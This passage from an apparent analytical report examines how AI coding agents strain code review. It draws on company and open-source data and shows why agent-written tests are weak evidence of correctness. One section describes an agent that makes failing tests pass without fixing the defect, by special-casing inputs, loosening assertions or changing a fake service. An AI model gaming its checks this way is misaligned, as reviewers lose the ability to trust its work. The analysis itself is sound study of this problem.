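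Other studies found no saving. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which reviewers spent 5.5% longer looking at a diff when they could also see patches suggested by AI, because they felt responsible for checking those too. The effect disappeared when the tool collapsed the patches for reviewers. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests. However, developers with the longest queues may be the most likely to try such tools, which could hide a real benefit.

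Tufano and colleagues gave some of their developers a review by GPT-4 to start from. Their reviews took 56 minutes on average, compared with 42 without help, though the difference was not statistically significant. The developers mostly looked where the AI had already commented, and the median review again found half of the planted issues. GPT-4 is an old model by now, but the researchers also gave developers a list of every planted issue, presented as an AI's review. Reviews that started from this list took 57 minutes. The developers usually reported all the issues, so d rose to almost 100%, but they still needed time to check each comment. Better models may therefore make reviews more accurate without making them quicker, as long as a person has to confirm what the AI found.

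A review costs much less if no person has to spend time on it. The best review agent that Yang and colleagues tested caught 71.9% of the known bugs within its first five comments, at an average cost of $2.97. At roughly 3 euros, even a review of the shop's wording change is worthwhile, because it saves about 7.20 euros. If a person spends three minutes on the agent's comments, the total cost rises to 7.50 euros and the review no longer pays for itself.

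These figures give some support to Monperrus's case against mandatory human review. In the benchmark, human reviewers and the best agent together caught 82.1% of the bugs, about ten percentage points more than the agent alone. For the shipping change, that improvement would save an expected 20 euros or so, but the human review costs 60. If the same defect could cost 20,000 euros, the expected saving would be about 200 euros, and the review would again be worth its cost.

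The ten points are uncertain. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs only because the researchers took about half from bugs that reviewers had already found and the rest from later bug reports. Agents also did up to 25.5% worse on two large company codebases, where bugs more often depended on knowledge of the project, so people may have more to add there. But the combined figure assumes that people search as widely after reading an AI review as they do without one, and the developers who started from GPT-4's comments searched less widely.

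## What company and open-source data show about review under AI output

After one software company told its engineers to double their output with AI, code review slowed and a growing share of changes went through without any human review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

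The company sells a customer-support platform to other businesses and sets no limit on what its engineers spend on AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%.

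### How much of the extra output came from AI

Developers who took up AI early were already producing far more than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would exaggerate AI's effect. He and colleagues used staggered difference-in-differences, a method for cases where people start at different times. It compares each developer's output before and after she started using AI, then subtracts the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

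Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 when she starts using AI, while the colleagues go from 20 to 22. Her output rose by 30% and theirs by 10%, so the estimated effect is 1.30 / 1.10 − 1, or about 18%. The basic model does this for everyone at once:

log(yᵢₜ) = αᵢ + β₁Aᵢₜ + β₂Mₜ + εᵢₜ

yᵢₜ is the number of pull requests that developer i opened in month t, and αᵢ is that developer's usual level. A is 1 in months when the developer used AI, M is 1 after the company set its goal, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. The coefficient β₁ is the effect of using AI. It was estimated at 0.354, which means 42% more pull requests, since e^0.354 is 1.42.

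That number depends a lot on the method. It falls to 22% when the model allows for anything that affected all developers in a given month. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who have not yet adopted, give 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues' main estimate is 46% by April 2026, which includes a gain that grows the longer people use the tools. AI probably raised output at this company, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

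Reviewers had to deal with the extra changes, whatever caused them. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into more pieces.

### Twice as many changes per reviewer

| Measure | Before the increase | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People who review (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 2.0 |
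| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a substantive review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with only a silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues call a human review substantive if it includes at least one written comment, and an approval silent if it has none. The share of pull requests with a substantive review almost halved, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests. If the two comparisons start from roughly the same period, the number with a substantive review rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21 / 39 = 1.67), and the number with no human review rose about ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11 = 9.0).

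The company's median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done about as much close reviewing as before, and most of the additional changes got an approval without comment, an AI review, or both.

A missing comment is weak evidence that nobody read the code. A colleague may read a change carefully and find nothing to say, and a comment like "nice work" counts as a substantive review. Half of the pull requests already went through without comment before the increase. Developers may also read an agent's code before they open the pull request, and these data would not show that.

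The review figures are also less secure than the output figures in one respect, because they describe one company over time with no comparison group. The difference-in-differences method therefore doesn't apply to them. Late in the study, the company began sending changes through AI review and automatic approval. Part of the fall in human review resulted from this policy, and He and colleagues can't say how far review would have fallen without it.

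### Where the delay arises

He and colleagues also compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the company set its goal, the AI-labelled ones waited about 15% longer for a first human review and took about 20% longer from that review to merge or rejection. The total time from first commit (a saved set of edits) to merge or rejection was 22% longer.

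Both kinds of change faced the same shortage of reviewers in any given month, so the shortage alone can't easily explain the difference. AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. This suggests that reviewers needed longer to understand the code or had more questions about it, rather than that they kept sending it back. But developers may also give AI different tasks, and the size of a change is only a rough measure of how hard it is to review.

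Company-wide delay figures could easily mislead a manager. Across all merged changes, the slowest tenth took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and that threshold then fell. Among changes with a substantive human review, the threshold rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because fewer changes went through the slow human review queue.

### What steady revert rates leave out

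The best evidence that less human review lets through no more faults is that reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of all pull requests. He et al. reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but many faults could still have got through.

If the shop merges a free-shipping rule that ignores discounts, the programmer will probably correct the rule in a new pull request once somebody notices, and keep the rest of the change. This adds a bug fix to the record but no revert. An unnoticed fault adds neither, and code that works but is hard to modify may never lead to a revert. Outages don't appear in the data either.

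The share can also stay flat while the number of reverts grows. By April 2026, AI use had led to an estimated 1.4 times as many reverts per developer, 1.8 times as many pull requests of all kinds, and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. He and colleagues had no access to the company's issue tracker, so they can't tell whether developers were clearing old bugs or repairing new ones.

The researchers did look for repairs. In the seven days after an AI-labelled change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after another change. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so these developers seem to have been busier in general rather than doing disproportionately more repairs. The check is sensible, but it misses repairs by colleagues and anything that surfaced after the two weeks it covered.

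### The same question at several hundred firms

One generous employer with a public target may not resemble other firms. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, uses a much larger sample from the analytics company Jellyfish to compare firms before and after each adopted coding agents. Chen and Stratton have revised the paper as the data grew, and the figures in most press reports come from an earlier edition.

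Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) describes the edition that circulated in October. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) summarises the revision of 14 November.

| | October edition | November edition |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | over 700 | 655 |
| Data until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
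| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Completed work | no significant change | +13.7%, borderline significance |
| Delay | +49%, submission to merge | +56.1%, submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

"Completed work" means issues or features that a firm marks as finished in a tracking system such as Jira. In October, this measure supported headlines that AI produced more code but no more software. That claim is too strong given the November estimate of 13.7% growth, though completed work still grew far less than the amount of code. Firms also differ in what they count as an issue, and finishing one is weak evidence of its value to customers.

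Both editions show large changes in review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* gives the October increase as 7.03 to 10.48 days on average. In the same edition, the share of pull requests that reviewers returned for corrections nearly doubled, and the share of employees who review code rose by 14%. In November, Chen and Stratton estimated that coding labour fell by 22.7% while review labour rose by 43.4%.

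Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams turn review into a rubber stamp, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper. He now describes review at these firms as a safeguard that works under heavy load, though he adds that companies paying for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. Bug reports per developer did not rise significantly, which supports his view, but bug reports, like reverts, miss faults nobody has noticed.

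The delays Chen and Stratton found don't necessarily contradict what He and colleagues saw. Time to approval is measured only for approved changes, so the average can rise while more changes skip human review altogether. At the company He and colleagues studied, changes with written comments took longer while a growing share of changes had no human review. The same split could exist elsewhere.

AI tools also write some of the comments, so the rise may not mean that people commented more on each pull request. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* puts the AI share at 23.3% in the October edition. If the 35% increase includes those comments, and there were hardly any before, then human comments per pull request barely changed (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.04). Reviewers may still have done more work in total, since there were more pull requests.

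A less careful data set points to slower review and less of it. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites Faros AI, another analytics vendor, which compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use across 22,000 developers. The median time in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Comparing extremes exaggerates changes, and this comparison doesn't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed between the two periods. If the 31.3% is a rise in the number of unreviewed merges, their share of all merges may even have fallen, because the total probably grew too.

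### Too many changes or worse drafts

The longer delays could come from the number of changes or from their quality. If volume is the cause, firms need more reviewers or fewer submissions. If drafts have become worse, better models could relieve reviewers without extra hiring or fewer submissions. According to Infobae, Chen and Stratton expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if quality improves. Their October data showed no such improvement.

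Delay alone can't settle this, because higher volume could plausibly account for all of it. In the queueing model from the section on review costs, the shop's team can review 10 changes a day, and an 8% rise in arrivals, from 8 a day to 8.66, would lengthen the average time by 49%. The firms in the October edition had 23% more pull requests, though they also had more people reviewing.

The doubling in requests for corrections is harder to explain by volume, because reviewers with more to read and no more time should, if anything, send back fewer changes. The size of pull requests doesn't explain much either. There were 30% more lines in 23% more pull requests, so each was only about 6% longer on average. Chen and Stratton's own model also implies that drafts got worse, according to Woodruff.

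Requests for corrections could rise even if an agent's code were as good as a person's. A programmer who used to reread her work before submitting it may now send the agent's first draft straight to a colleague, who finds the problems she would have found. Reviewers may also have become stricter because they expect AI code to contain mistakes.

Data from He and colleagues give less support to the idea that AI drafts are worse, since AI-labelled changes needed no more rounds of revision than others. The company in their data was unusually keen on AI and may have learned to use it better, or its reviewers may have let more through. Draft quality probably contributes, along with volume, at the firms in Chen and Stratton's sample. An experiment could separate the effects of quality and volume by giving reviewers a fixed number of changes of similar size and difficulty, some written by people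 and some by agents, without telling them which.

### Open-source projects

Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite trend for agent pull requests on GitHub, where human review became more common between mid-2025 and early 2026. Open-source projects have little reason to follow the same trend as a company with its own target, so neither trend is a good basis for predicting the other.

Much of what researchers know about speed comes from the start of that period. Li, Zhang and Hassan's AIDev collection of agent pull requests has since roughly doubled to 932,791. He and colleagues summarise research on open-source pull requests as finding that agents' changes merged faster than people's but were accepted less often. The faster merging is less impressive if many of those changes had no human reviewer to wait for. It also can't be compared directly with the 20% delay at He's company, because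 that comparison started only once a person had begun to review.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub by June 2026. GitHub now lets projects limit how many pull requests outsiders can have open, or turn pull requests off. Some developers review changes inside their conversation with the agent, using tools such as Zed's Delta, so no pull request records the review. Future counts of unreviewed changes may therefore include some that a person read closely, and miss projects that no longer accept pull requests.

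### From code written to software released

More code helps users only if it reaches them. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the increase in code remains at each step from writing to release, using more than 100,000 GitHub developers and usage records from Microsoft. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, when far fewer people used such tools. All figures here come from the May 2026 edition. Infobae's October article mentions a sample of over 500,000 developers, which may come from a later edition.

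For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone), the estimated increases were:

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files touched | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Considered separately, agents that work alongside the developer showed a similar pattern, with 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. In four large app stores, Demirer and colleagues found more new apps but no increase in use of new apps during their first three months.

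They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines what arrives from the previous stage with human effort. A number called the elasticity of substitution describes how well one can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, the output of a stage is then

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is what arrives, H is human effort, and both start at 1. If X doubles and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of X would raise it by only 26%, whereas doubling both would double Y. People are the scarce input in this model, and more code from agents soon stops helping.

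The model doesn't show which people. Most of the drop in the table, from 17.3 to 2.5, happens before review. Much of that probably comes from wordier code and drafts that developers throw away. The later drop, from 2.5 to 1.3, covers both review and everything between a merge and a release. A release can also contain any number of changes. If the shop publishes one every Friday, it will have 52 a year whether each contains ten changes or fifty.

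### Whether review is the bottleneck

Chen and Stratton conclude that code review becomes the bottleneck, and many engineering leaders agree. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that directors began telling him this around January 2026. IT Brew reports that 85% of the 1,528 professionals in a GitLab survey said AI had moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing and validating it. LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* reaches the same conclusion. Larridin cites LinearB's finding that AI-assisted pull requests were 2.6 times as large at the 75th percentile. LinearB and Larridin sell tools for measuring engineering work, and GitLab sells a platform that covers review, so all three benefit if customers worry about review.

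Octopus Deploy disagrees. By its figures, 92% of teams deploy changes in batches rather than independently. It argues that batching is a sign of the real obstacle, such as manual checks, an approval board that meets too rarely, or a difficult deployment process. Octopus Deploy sells deployment software, so it has a commercial interest in this diagnosis.

Faster review is useless if approved changes then go unreleased, as the argument says, but batching alone isn't evidence that they do. If the shop's reviewers approve 10 changes a day and it releases all 50 on Friday, some customers wait a few days longer, but the shop still delivers 50 changes a week. More reviewers would raise that number, whereas daily releases would only deliver the same changes sooner. Batching limits how many changes the shop delivers only if the release step can't handle the whole batch, and the 92% figure doesn't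 show how often that happens.

O'Reilly reports that total activity on CircleCI, a service that runs automated builds and tests, rose by 59%, while the median team's activity on the main branch, where merged code lives, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Changes may be failing automated checks before review, waiting for a reviewer, or breaking when developers combine them, but these totals don't show which.

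The bottleneck may also come before any code exists, when teams decide what to build. Ng calls this the "Product Management Bottleneck" in lecture slides for a Stanford course. When engineers can build prototypes very quickly, teams spend a larger share of their time gathering feedback and choosing what to build, and he sees them moving towards one product manager per engineer. The new apps that few people use fit this view, although Demirer and colleagues note that users may need time to discover them.

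Recording when each change is opened, first reviewed, approved, merged and released would settle much of the dispute. Changes piling up before approval would suggest that the bottleneck is review, or a later step if they pile up after approval. If reviewers and the release process both had spare capacity but customers still got little they wanted, the problem would be deciding what to build. A company could get better evidence by giving some randomly chosen teams more reviewer hours and counting the finished features that reach customers.

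The company that He and colleagues studied comes closest to such a test. When it let more changes skip human review, the overall delay fell and merging continued at a high rate, so review had probably been holding up merges there. But He and colleagues had no release records, so they can't show that customers received more. GitLab's handbook page *Non-Linear Productivity* places the company's bottleneck in the steps that follow writing the code, which include review but also work such as planning how to roll a change out or undo it.

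Firms will act on their answer to this question before better data arrive. Woodruff reports a five-year simulation by Chen and Stratton in which software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review keeps its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. The larger increase depends on nothing else limiting output. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue that increase by approving more changes automatically, because this shortens the time to approval just as faster human review would.

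### How much of this work was unattended

These studies provide less evidence about unattended runs than their references to agents suggest. He et al. know which developers used AI tools and how much, but not whether anyone watched the tools work. Chen and Stratton identify when a firm adopted agents, but its developers could then use them however they liked. According to Platform Engineering (2026), Jellyfish's data show that autonomous agents opened only about 1% of pull requests at the median company and about 10% at the 90th percentile.

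Demirer and colleagues do separate the two kinds. Adding agents that work alone raised the cumulative effect on commits from 140% to 180%, or about 17% more commits than developers made with the earlier tools. Most of the review load in all these data therefore probably comes from work that a person had the chance to follow. Reviews of unattended work would probably take longer than these studies found.

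## Why the agent's own tests are the evidence that remains

The reviewer at the shop has 100 minutes to approve 16 changes made by unattended agents, or about six minutes for each. Every change comes with a lot of material that seems to show it is sound, but she can't examine much of it in that time, so she depends on whatever a machine has already checked.

### What arrives with an unattended change

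| What arrives | What checks it when time is short | Does it run the new code? | Does it concern the new requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | At most a glance | No | Yes, but the reader has to work out how |
| Agent's summary | Nobody | No | Yes, as the agent understood it |
| Log of the run | Software that looks for dangerous actions, if anything | No, but it records earlier runs | In places |
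| Older tests | The server runs them | Sometimes | Rarely |
| New tests | The server runs them, but nobody checks the expected results | Usually | Yes, as the agent understood it |
| Type and style checks | The server runs them | No | No |
| Automated review | Nobody, unless someone reads the comments | Usually not | Yes, if the reviewing model knows the requirement |

A reviewer who knows the team's rules and has 40 minutes could judge the change from the diff. Hardly anyone reads the agent's log. The summary takes only seconds to read, but it comes from the same model that wrote the code.

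Type and style checks run on every change, but they don't check whether the code charges the right shipping fee. A type checker confirms, without running the program, that the code never does something like adding a number to a name. Fees of 0 and 4.90 euros are both numbers, so the type checker accepts either for an order of 50 euros.

The older tests run the program, and they often record what people decided about it in the past. But because they were written before the new requirement, they can show that the change broke something old, not that the new behaviour is right. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that existing tests ran none of the changed lines in 64.8% of the merged Python pull requests they measured.

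That leaves the new tests, which for new behaviour are often the only item that both runs the code and at least partly specifies what it should do.

This argument by elimination doesn't hold for every change. Existing tests already specify the required behaviour if an agent reorganises code without altering what it does, or if a person has written a failing test for a bug and the agent only has to make it pass. Someone may also try the feature by hand and compare the result with what they wanted. An automated review can also be better evidence than the agent's tests, even if it only reads the code. The best review agent in Yang and colleagues' benchmark caught most of the known bugs, and few test suites written by whoever introduced the bugs would do as well.

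Many agent changes include no new tests. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) found that 31% of agents' pull requests to popular GitHub projects changed a test file in January 2025, rising to 52% by July. If a change adds new behaviour without tests, a passing test run shows little more than that the change didn't break older behaviour.

The agent's tests are therefore the only checked evidence for one common kind of change, in which the agent adds new behaviour and tests for it, and nobody tries the result or reads it closely. The server checks that the code passes the tests, but it can't check whether either matches what the shop wanted.

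### Who decides what counts as evidence

Ververs and colleagues asked developers who should do each of 19 tasks, on a scale from "the human alone" to "the agent alone". Among the 171 respondents who used coding agents at least monthly, 73% gave "defining what counts as evidence it works" wholly or mainly to the human. For implementing a change and checking it with tests and style checks, 66% chose the agent.

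The two answers are compatible if a person states in advance which tests a change has to pass. If she only asks for passing tests, the agent chooses the tests and so decides what counts as evidence.

Most respondents (86%) also said the human should make the final judgement that a change is ready to ship. For reviewing a change for gaps and risks, 36% chose the human, 36% the agent and 28% both about equally. Respondents were saying who *should* do the work, so their answers may be more cautious than what they do when they are busy. One respondent wrote that reading the agent's code soon becomes boring and repetitive, until "I just sign a contract where the machine says it works".

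Ververs and colleagues also asked when people would rather work alongside the agent than hand over a task and judge the result. About a third of agent users preferred to work alongside it on a familiar task whose result is easy to check, compared with 78% on an unfamiliar task where mistakes would not be obvious. Choosing this way is sensible, but it requires people to recognise before the run starts which tasks could hide mistakes, and some of those tasks look routine.

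### A customer who pays twice

Some card payments at the shop fail for passing reasons, such as an overloaded computer at the bank. The programmer tells an agent to "retry failed charges" and goes home. By morning it has written this:

```
def charge_order(service, total):
    for attempt in range(3):
        answer = service.charge(total)
        if answer == "ok":
            return "paid"
    return "unpaid"
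```

The function tries up to three times to charge the card through the payment service and stops when the service returns "ok". If the service returns "declined", no money has moved and the shop can safely try again. A "timeout" means that no answer arrived within the shop's time limit. The service may never have received the request, or it may have taken 60 euros from the customer and been slow to confirm. The code treats both cases as a failed charge and tries again, so in the second case the customer may pay 120 euros.

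The agent can't test this on real cards, and it can't make the real service time out on request. It does what most programmers would do and writes a fake payment service, which gives prepared answers and counts the money taken:

```
class FakeService:
    def __init__(self, answers):
        self.answers = answers
        self.taken = 0

    def charge(self, total):
        answer = self.answers.pop(0)
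        if answer == "ok":
            self.taken += total
        return answer
```

Then it writes the test:

```
service = FakeService(["timeout", "ok"])
assert charge_order(service, 60) == "paid"
assert service.taken == 60
```

The last line checks that the customer paid only once. It passes because the fake service takes money only when it returns "ok", never when it times out. The code also assumes that a timeout means no money moved, so the test would pass even if that assumption were wrong for the real service.

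Another test, with three declined charges, reaches the function's last line. The tests now run every line of the new code, and the whole suite passes. The agent can also show that its timeout test failed on the old code, which tried only once, so it has followed the rules of test-driven development.

The rest of the material doesn't help the reviewer either. The older tests never involved a timeout. The reviewer might read in the summary that the shop now retries failed charges and that tests confirm customers pay only once, and be wrongly reassured about double charges.

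A reviewer who has worked with payments would probably find the fault in the diff within a minute. The problem is well known, and the usual solution is to send the same identification number with every attempt so that the service can detect a repeat. A good agent may well do this without being told, and an automated reviewer may ask for it. The example therefore shows how a serious fault can pass a sensible-looking test, but not how often that happens.

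### The oracle problem

If the fake service took the 60 euros before answering "timeout", the test would fail because the service would have taken 120 euros instead of 60. But whoever wrote the fake would have to know that a payment can go through despite a timeout, and an agent that took this into account would probably have written the function differently too.

Testing researchers call the general difficulty the oracle problem. Given an input, how can anyone tell the correct behaviour from an incorrect one? The standard survey is by Barr, Harman and colleagues, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). It defines a test oracle D as a function that labels a sequence of inputs and observations, a, as acceptable or not. The function may be partial, meaning that it has no verdict on some sequences. The survey compares D with the "ground truth" G, an imaginary oracle that always gives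 the right answer:

- D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), so that whatever the test accepts really is correct.
- D is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), so that the test accepts everything that is correct.

The agent's payment test is unsound because it accepts a second charge after a timeout. An incomplete test instead rejects correct code, as a test would if it required the old fee of 4.90 euros on an order of 50. People tend to notice incomplete tests because they fail when someone writes the right code, but unsound tests keep passing, so nobody has a reason to look at them.

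Barr and colleagues describe several sources for an oracle. A formal specification is one, but the shop has only the instruction to retry failed charges. An earlier version of the program is another, but the old code never retried. Some faults, such as crashes, are obvious in any program, but a double charge doesn't crash anything. When none of these is adequate, the last source is a person who knows the informal rules and expectations for the program.

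In an unattended run, the agent has to work out the expected output itself. Before language models, testing tools could generate thousands of inputs but usually couldn't determine the right output for each, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. An agent can write a plausible expected result in seconds, which removes much of the labour, but the result can still be wrong. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* describes oracles, the means of judging whether an output is right, as useful tools that sometimes lead people to the wrong decision. This was already true when people wrote all of them.

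### Mistakes that separate authors share

Having a second agent write the tests without seeing the code would help, but separate authors often make mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson showed this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

They were testing N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions side by side and uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two particular versions will fail together on one input in a million. Engineers were already using the approach in aircraft and railway signalling.

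Knight and Leveson gave students at two universities the same specification for a program and told them not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each of the 27 versions had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

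Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But versions often failed together, with as many as eight failing on the same input. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more versions would have failed on about 127 inputs if their failures had been independent, but this happened on 1,255. The embedded-systems writer Ganssle quotes a passage in which Knight and Leveson reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

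Their explanation was that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people tend to make mistakes in the same places, such as at boundary values. When asked which parts were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The experiment was limited to a single problem, and most of the students had little work experience. Two versions can also fail on the same input in different ways, and comparing their outputs would then still reveal a fault.

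In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors. The Shape of Code reports that the agents wrote 69 versions from the same specification, 23 each in Pascal, Rust and Python, and that 21 failed the acceptance test. If the Pascal versions had failed independently, joint failures would have been expected on 6 inputs, but they occurred on 426. The figures were 6 and 424 for Rust, and 57 and 424 for Python. The agents' programs seem to have failed less often than the students' did, but they tended to fail together, even though different companies had built the agents.

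An agent that writes its own tests has even less separation than this, because the code and the tests come from the same model, instruction and record of the run. But a test only states the expected result, which a second version of the program would have to compute. The agent can write down that an order of 50 euros ships free without getting the comparison in the code right. If it understands the rule but types the wrong sign, the test will catch the slip, whereas if it misunderstands the rule, the code and the test will probably be wrong in the same way. An agent's tests should therefore be much better at finding slips than misunderstandings.

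### How much a green mark should change the estimate

A reviewer needs to know how likely a change is to be wrong, given that it is green. Let p be the chance of a defect before anyone runs the tests, and q the share of defective changes that pass them. If correct code always passes, Bayes' rule gives

P(defect | green) = pq / (pq + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 20%. Of 100 changes, 80 are correct and pass, and 20 are defective. The value of the green mark then depends entirely on how many of those 20 also pass:

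| Defective changes that pass (q) | Defective and green | Correct and green | Chance that a green change is defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 80 | 7% |
| 60% | 12 | 80 | 13% |
| 90% | 18 | 80 | 18% |
| 100% | 20 | 80 | 20% |

In the earlier example of the shop's shipping change, a full review was worth doing when the chance of a defect was above 6%, or above 12% when the queue was long. A green mark from good tests lowers that chance to 7%, so a reviewer with a long queue can reasonably skip the full review. The mark looks the same when the tests let 90% of defects through, but the chance is then still 18% and she should do the review.

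The 60% row could describe a mixture of slips and misunderstandings. Suppose that half of the 20 defects are misunderstandings, all of which pass the tests, and the other half are slips, of which a fifth pass. Then 10 misunderstandings and 2 slips remain, and the share of defects that are misunderstandings has risen from half to five sixths. If these numbers are roughly right, a reviewer with six minutes should spend them checking whether the change does what the shop wanted, and leave typing errors to the tests.

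A second check adds little if its errors come from the same misunderstanding as the tests' errors, so the useful checks are those whose errors have a different source. Suppose an automated reviewer also lets 30% of defective changes through and never rejects a correct one. If its errors are independent of the tests' errors, it misses only 30% of the 6 remaining defects, and the chance that a passing change is defective falls from 7% to 2%. If it misses 70% of those defects, the chance falls only to 5%, and if it misses all of them, the chance stays at 7%.

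### What happens when the agent stops at green

These figures apply to a single test run on a finished change, but a coding agent runs its tests throughout its work and often stops only when they pass. This pushes q towards 100%, because when a defective change fails the tests, the agent keeps working on it until it passes.

Suppose again that 20 of 100 first drafts are defective and that 6 of those pass the agent's tests. The agent keeps working on the other 14. If it repairs all 14, it submits 6 defective changes. If it repairs 7 and makes the other 7 pass without removing the defect, it submits 13. If it makes all 14 pass without repairing any, it submits 20. In all three cases, the reviewer receives 100 changes that pass the agent's tests.

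The tests may have caught many defects before the reviewer saw anything, but every change the agent submits passes them, including the defective ones. A reviewer who knows that 13% of this agent's submissions are defective can't lower that figure for a particular change because it passed, since 13% is already the defect rate among changes that passed.

An agent can get its tests to pass without fixing the defect. It can make the code work only for the inputs in the test, loosen an assertion, or change the fake service. It can do any of these without intending to cheat. A failing test may itself be wrong and need changing, and with nobody watching, the agent has to decide for itself whether the code or the test is at fault.

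A wrong test can also lead the agent to break correct code. Suppose the agent's first draft checked whether a charge had gone through before retrying it. If the fake payment service in its test didn't support that check, the test would fail. The easiest fix would be to remove the check, which would introduce the double charge.

### Whether writing tests improves the code

Besides convincing a reviewer, agent-written tests can show the agent its mistakes while it can still correct them. *REAgent (2026)*, which describes a system for resolving reported software issues, says that many of the system's generated tests are imperfect but can still substantially improve the results. The claim concerns the developers' own system, but the reasoning is sound. In the calculation above, an agent that repaired all 14 failing drafts would cut its defect rate from 20% to 6%, even though the reviewer would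 learn nothing from the green mark on each submission.

It is less clear how much of this benefit appears in practice. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An issue counts as solved if the agent's code passes the benchmark's own tests, so the tests the agent writes don't affect the score directly.

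Models that wrote more tests were not generally more successful. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions and ran four of them again on the same issues:

| Model | New instruction | Issues solved before | Issues solved after |
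|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new test files | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new test files | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new test files | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new test files | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The two models that had to stop writing test files did slightly worse. Together they failed 113 issues they had solved before and solved 91 they had failed. Chance could plausibly produce that gap, but so could a real benefit of a few percentage points from writing tests. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.4 points worse to 1.2 points better.

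The experiment is also a weak test of whether testing itself helps. Agents that wrote no new test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a few lines of code directly. The agents didn't always follow the instruction, and Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once per issue. Fixing a reported bug in a project that already has tests also differs from adding new behaviour, where the agent has less to check its work against. Still, the results suggest that asking these models for more test files is not a reliable way to get better code.

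The contents of the files help explain this. Chen and colleagues examined tests written by five models, and in all five, commands that print a value outnumbered assertions that check one. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print commands and 5 assertions per issue. Printing is a sensible way for an agent, like a programmer, to find out what a program does. But a file that only prints values will finish without an error whether the values are right or wrong, and during an unattended run only the agent sees what it printed.

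Agents also ran their new tests more often on issues they failed to solve, averaging 6.45 runs per issue compared with 4.82 on those they solved. Hard issues probably cause both the extra runs and the failures, so a high run count is only a weak sign that the agent failed.

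## How much agent-written tests have been found to show

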